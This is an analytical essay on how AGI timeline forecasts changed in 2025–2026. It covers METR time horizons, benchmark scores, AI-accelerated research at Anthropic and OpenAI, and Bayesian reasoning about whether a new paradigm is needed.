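Forecasters revised their dates repeatedly between early 2025 and mid-2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave unusually precise probabilities for the full automation of AI research. At the start of 2025, he put the chance at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%. He explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that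 he had thought progress might be very fast that year, but it had been only somewhat faster than usual.

In early 2026 he raised the chance for the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, slightly above where he had started. New models had beaten his expectations several times in a row. He had also underestimated AI on software tasks whose results are easy to check and which need few new ideas. He had expected AI to handle such tasks when they were about four times as long as the ones it could manage on METR's usual tests, but the actual factor was around twenty.

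In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that most ways of automating AI research before 2028 would need a large breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. The surprises that shortened his forecast a few months later seem to have come without such a breakthrough. Wiblin could find no better explanation for them than more data, more computation and more reinforcement learning.

Other forecasts followed a similar path.

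| Forecast | Early 2025 | Late 2025 or start of 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 25% | 15% | just under 30% |
| Metaculus date for the first general AI | July 2031 | November 2033 | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | not comparable | late 2029 | mid-2028 |

The last Metaculus figure comes from the site's July 2026 question list, which also gave August 2028 for a weaker milestone, "weakly general AI". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the change in Kokotajlo's median, and Lifland moved by a similar amount. In August they reported only slightly shorter dates.

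In 2025, the case for later dates rested partly on cost. Reasoning models do better when they think for longer, and 80,000 Hours reported that more than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking. If so, progress would soon become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research then compared the cost of AI with the cost of human labour on METR's tasks. It found that the models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. The cost of using AI stayed at around 3% of the human cost. Wiblin, who had relied on the earlier analysis, partly withdrew his conclusion. He now thinks the events of 2026 should bring AGI forward by about a year.

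Paul Christiano, who now works on AI for the US government, changed his forecast more. In March 2026 he wrote, in a personal capacity, that events were around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, and that transformative AI in one to four years was consistent with existing trends.

Even a good forecaster should expect to change a forecast somewhat, so reversals like Greenblatt's need not be mere changes of mood. If someone starts with a probability p and always uses new evidence correctly, the squares of all the later changes will on average add up to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a 25% forecast, that is 0.19. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes, of 10 and 15 points, add up to about 0.03, a sixth of that total, in a little over a quarter of the time to his deadline. His forecast has therefore moved less than one would expect on average.

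Agreement between forecasters is less reassuring, since ten people who shorten their timelines in the same month may all be responding to one model release. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found that three ways of predicting an automated coder gave similar dates. The three methods extrapolated METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three track the progress of language models, so an unexpected slowdown in that progress would probably make them all wrong.

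The project's forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A missed date would therefore no longer count against a forecast if laboratories or governments slowed development, as two laboratories briefly did in the summer of 2026.

### Which routes delivered

The published lists contain many routes, and nearly all the progress so far has come from one of them.

| Route | Who listed it | Result by October 2026 |
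|---|---|---|
| Large neural networks trained with ever more computation | Cotra, Kokotajlo, *Paths to high-level machine intelligence*, Qureshi | Produced the leading AI systems |
| Automated AI research | Qureshi | Has begun to speed up work at the leading laboratories |
| Whole brain emulation | Bostrom, Kokotajlo, *Paths to high-level machine intelligence* | No working emulation of a human brain |
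| Evolving intelligence in a simulated world | Bostrom, Kokotajlo, *Paths to high-level machine intelligence* | No system that competes with language models |
| Biological enhancement of people | Bostrom | No superintelligent people |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Bostrom | Medical uses, but no superintelligence |

Automated research is the only other route that has made much progress, though estimates of how much differ widely. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. A METR study found a speed-up of only 4–20%, though METR thought this was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. These gains come from language models, so this route would have made no progress if scaling had failed early.

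Forecasts of short timelines look better than they did in 2020, but counting many possible routes has contributed little to that. Suppose two forecasters in 2020 each gave transformative AI a 30% chance by 2035. The first put the whole 30% on large neural networks. The second gave five independent routes, including neural networks, a 7% chance each, which makes the chance that at least one succeeds about 30%. If neural networks do produce transformative AI by 2035, the two forecasters will deserve equal credit for the date, but the first will have given neural networks more than four times as much probability as the second.

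The second forecaster has a reasonable defence, because in 2014 it was hard to know which route would succeed, and spreading the probability across several was a sensible way to avoid missing the right one. Bostrom's list included artificial intelligence, and large neural networks are one form of it. A list can also help people take an unfamiliar route seriously before there is much evidence for it.

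The other routes' lack of results is also weaker evidence against them than it looks. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on neural networks and very little on simulated evolution or brain emulation, so the lack of results mostly shows that few people tried those routes. It does count against anyone who expected them to succeed by now without much investment, and against forecasts that gave them a large share of the probability of transformative AI in the 2020s.

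The successful route has seen more variety within it, as developers moved from training on more text to two kinds of reinforcement learning and longer thinking. 80,000 Hours points out that each method eventually gave smaller returns, but that the companies have so far always found something else to scale. A 2020 argument that neural networks would keep improving because there were several ways to improve them would have been right. That argument is also disjunctive, but its alternatives all depend on the same kind of network, much the same chips and the same few companies.

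## What recent progress and the lack of a new paradigm imply

By late 2026 those networks had nearly perfect scores on some of the hardest tests written for them, but they were still poor at the parts of research that are hard to grade as right or wrong. The high scores show how fast the current approach is improving, but they are weaker evidence that it will lead all the way to transformative AI.

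### Mathematics and the capabilities index

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI revised the test between the two scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems instead of 50, and the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may have lowered AI scores somewhat in 2025, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

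In his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski said that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, often assuming what it was meant to prove. He said newer models still made such errors, which were only harder to spot. The Tier 4 score and an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture in May 2026 make it hard to see such errors as a lasting limit.

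A test that models can max out in fourteen months is of little use for tracking a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lasts longer because it combines many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so released models have improved fast and at a fairly steady rate.

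### Time horizons

Index points have no obvious meaning outside the index, which is one reason people prefer METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates a system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

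METR's estimates of time horizons and their doubling time depend on which tasks it uses. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones (METR 2026). Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the rest.

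METR also can't estimate the time horizon of a system that succeeds at nearly every task, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. This is why it distrusts its own figures above 16 hours.

Two re-analyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

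METR's curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, while difficulty rose fairly evenly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the growth between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and the models of early 2025 (about an hour) less impressive than it looked, but it does not discount the growth since then.

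Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take a person months involve other people. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or it might mean that the AI could do the whole job alone. No task in the set involves repeated exchanges with a person, so the data don't show which is true.

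*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published in November 2026, which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

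The failure at designing evaluations matters more for timelines, because choosing what to test is part of AI research. It is also the kind of weakness Benson-Tilsen would expect if language models lacked something essential. But models have failed completely at many tasks shortly before becoming good at them, so one round of poor results cannot show whether an essential idea is missing or the ability is developing more slowly than others.

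### Success on real research tasks

Data from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems because they cover tasks that employees needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

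The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Their success also depended on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

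Naam reads the same data much more pessimistically, because he looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts this at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons are much longer, at about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

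Part of this gap comes from how the two sources measure human time. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- to fourfold. At one doubling every four months, benchmark results grow by that factor in seven or eight months, so a gap of constant size would hardly affect a forecast for 2035.

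Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This is compatible with the large gains on longer tasks, since agents can get better at long jobs while still making occasional mistakes in short ones. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. But if the gap is widening, forecasts that extrapolate METR's horizons are too early, by more each year.

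### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. This is consistent with the 26% figure, because even if Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest went on at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

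Two months later METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, arrived at a higher figure. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main measurement was Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A technical report on one of Anthropic's released models had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

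METR attributed very roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The estimate is sensitive to the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimate. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation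 was not the cause, but this does not rule out other inputs.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

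In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit. The extrapolation assumes that AI will speed up every necessary kind of work. If transformative AI was ten years away at the old pace, doubling the pace of all the work would bring it to five years. But if half of the work depended on judgement that AI does not speed up, and had to follow the other half, it would still take seven and a half years.

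### Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm

All these gains came from language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning. In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length on tasks with checkable answers, and whether that counts as a new paradigm is a matter of definition.

Demski calls it a pivot, and he counts chat training in 2022 as another. His first argument was simpler. GPT-1 wrote like a primary school pupil, GPT-3 like a high school student and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from human writing, so the human range is a natural place to stop. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had put it. He relied instead on the fact that developers had twice changed their training to get past such a limit, so on his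 account something like a second route has already worked where the first fell short.

However, this was hardly a separate route, because reinforcement learning of this kind starts from a model already pretrained on text and can only strengthen successful reasoning if the model sometimes succeeds. The change therefore supports Demski's view that developers can adapt when one way of improving language models stops yielding progress, but it is poor evidence about what they would do if language models as a whole stopped yielding progress.

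| What counts as a new paradigm | Latest example | Record of the "new paradigm" half of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A new training stage | Reasoning, 2024 | Two successes since 2022, both within language models |
| A new network design | The transformer, 2017 | No successor that clearly does better |
| A new way of learning | Modern deep learning, 2010 | Nothing comparable |

Forecasters have to score a forecast by the definition of "new paradigm" they used when they made it. Someone who said in 2021 that AGI needed an advance as large as the transformer cannot now count reasoning models as that advance. A sceptic who said that language models would never reason without a new paradigm also cannot describe reasoning models as ordinary scaling now that they work.

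Even by Demski's generous count, the next pivot may be behind schedule. The first two came twenty-two months apart, and by November 2026 another twenty-six months had passed without a third. A third may soon be needed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicts that the speed-up will end in 2026 or 2027. As long as reinforcement learning takes up only a small part of the computing budget, a developer can increase it tenfold without spending much more in total. Once it takes up half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. No clear sign of this slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but the predicted period still had a year to run.

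### Wentworth's two scenarios

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of how minds form abstract concepts in the hope of making AI safe, made a forecast in late 2024 that depended on whether reasoning models would reach what he called criticality. By this he meant the ability to improve themselves without human help in more than narrow ways. He guessed, without confidence, that they would not and that people were far too excited about them. In that case, he thought AGI probably needed one more advance as large as the transformer, about ten years seemed reasonable, and another AI winter was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he thought criticality was two to three years away.

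The AI winter did not come, and companies kept increasing their spending. In November 2026 Anthropic had what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster stock market debut. How much should this have changed the mind of someone who started with Wentworth's view?

He gave no exact probabilities, so the following ones are assumptions. Suppose the forecaster began with a 60% chance that reasoning models were overrated. If they were, there was a 40% chance of getting through the next two years without a slump, and if they were not, a 98% chance. Then:

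P(overrated given no slump) = (0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 38%

The early scenario has gone from less likely to more likely only because investors did not lose confidence. This is the weak point of the calculation, because whether a slump occurs depends on investment as well as capability. Reasoning models could be a dead end on the way to AGI and still earn enough from programmers and office workers to keep investors happy. The more likely this is, the weaker the absence of a slump is as evidence for the early scenario.

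| Chance of no slump if reasoning models were overrated | Chance that they were overrated, after no slump |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 80% | 55% |

Given how much revenue AI companies now have, the last two rows seem more realistic in hindsight. But Wentworth said that a winter was likely, so a forecaster who switches to those rows only after no winter came is protecting the original view.

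The fact that criticality has not yet arrived is also evidence for the late scenario. The early scenario placed it between late 2026 and late 2027, and in November 2026 people still directed the research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If criticality had a 25% chance of arriving by then under the early scenario, and practically none under the late one, the probability of the late scenario rises from 38% to 45%. Another year without criticality would be much stronger evidence.

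There may also be a third scenario between these two. A reader of Wentworth's next annual report, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), asked how his timelines had changed and suggested that progress might continue with criticality still about five years off. This scenario also involves no slump, so some of the probability that the late scenario loses should go to it. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow future in which investment pauses without collapsing, and AI doubles the speed at which people search for new ideas but does not find the ideas itself. A twofold acceleration like the one METR reported could therefore occur in a slow world as well as a fast one.

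### Three years without a new paradigm

Wentworth's late scenario requires an advance as large as the transformer, and none had clearly appeared by November 2026. To estimate how much evidence this absence provides, suppose a forecaster in late 2023 thought it equally likely that such advances come every 5 years on average or every 25. The forecaster's expected rate would then have been 12% a year, the average of 20% and 4%.

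With constant hazard rates, the chance of three years without an advance is 55% if advances come every 5 years on average and 89% if they come every 25. If the two rates start with equal weight, three such years reduce the weight on the faster rate to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.89), or 38%. The expected rate falls by only a sixth, to about 10% a year, because three years without an advance were quite likely under either hypothesis.

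The estimate depends more on what counts as a new paradigm than on three years passing without one. If reasoning models count, one new paradigm arrived in those three years instead of none. The weight on the faster rate then rises to 76% and the expected rate to 16%. Two forecasters who start with the same beliefs and see the same events can therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions if they define a paradigm differently.

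With a fixed deadline, the lost time also matters. Suppose a new paradigm needs five years of development and the deadline is the end of 2035, so the advance must come by the end of 2030. At the end of 2023, seven years were left and the chance was 50%. At the end of 2026, four years are left and the chance is 30%. The chance would have fallen to 35% even if the forecaster had learned nothing about the rate, so three-quarters of the drop comes from having less time left.

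Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that leading laboratories will not risk new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, the years since 2023 were not a full test of how easy such paradigms are to find, which weakens the evidence further. If the search went on at a third of full strength, three calendar years amount to one year of searching. The weight on the faster rate then falls only to 46%, and the expected rate at full strength is still about 11%.

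This supports early dates less than it seems to. The 11% applies to a full search, and a search a third as strong succeeds a third as often, or just under 4% a year. Anyone who attributes the lack of a new paradigm to how few people are looking should also expect one to take longer, at least until scaling stops producing gains.

### Davidson's method

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors treats the absence of AGI itself in a similar way. He called the priors semi-informative because they use a little general knowledge, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed, and leave out any judgement of how close AI now seems. In the simplest version, where *f* is the chance of success in the first year and *n* years have since passed without success:

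P(success in the next year) = 1 / (1/f + n)

Davidson's central value for *f* was 1 in 300, with research starting in 1956. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, which lowered the yearly chance to 1 in 364. Over the 16 years to 2036, this adds up to his 4% estimate for calendar years. Six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370, because the estimated chance of AGI in those years was already low.

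Paradigms are different because they are much more common. If the chance of a new one is 12% in the first year, Davidson's formula gives 8.8% after three years without one, lower than the 10% from the two hypotheses above. This is because the formula allows for a wider range of possible rates, including some well above 20%, and three years without a new paradigm make those high rates much less likely.

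Davidson also measures effort in researchers and in computation, which addresses Alexander's point. For a new paradigm, the right measure would be the effort spent looking for one, and by that measure there may have been few trials since 2023. But if trials are counted in computation, there have been very many attempts to reach AGI by scaling, and their failure so far is stronger evidence than a count of six calendar years would suggest. That failure has to be weighed against what the attempts have achieved, which Davidson's method deliberately ignores.

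### More weight on one route

Together, these changes can raise the chance of transformative AI while making that chance depend more on language models. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave scaling a 20% chance of producing transformative AI by 2035, and gave a new paradigm a 15% chance if scaling failed. The fallback formula gives a total of 32%, with 12 points from the new paradigm. After the results of 2026, the forecaster might raise scaling to 35% and lower the new paradigm to 12%. The total rises to 43%, with only 8 points from the new paradigm.

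The current, higher forecast would also fall further if language models turned out to be a dead end. It would drop from 43% to 12%, whereas the 2023 forecast would have dropped from 32% to 15%.

Automated research is not much of a fallback if language models fall short, because it depends on them too. A new paradigm that people discover without language models is still a separate route, but progress since 2023 has strengthened that part of the case for early dates the least.
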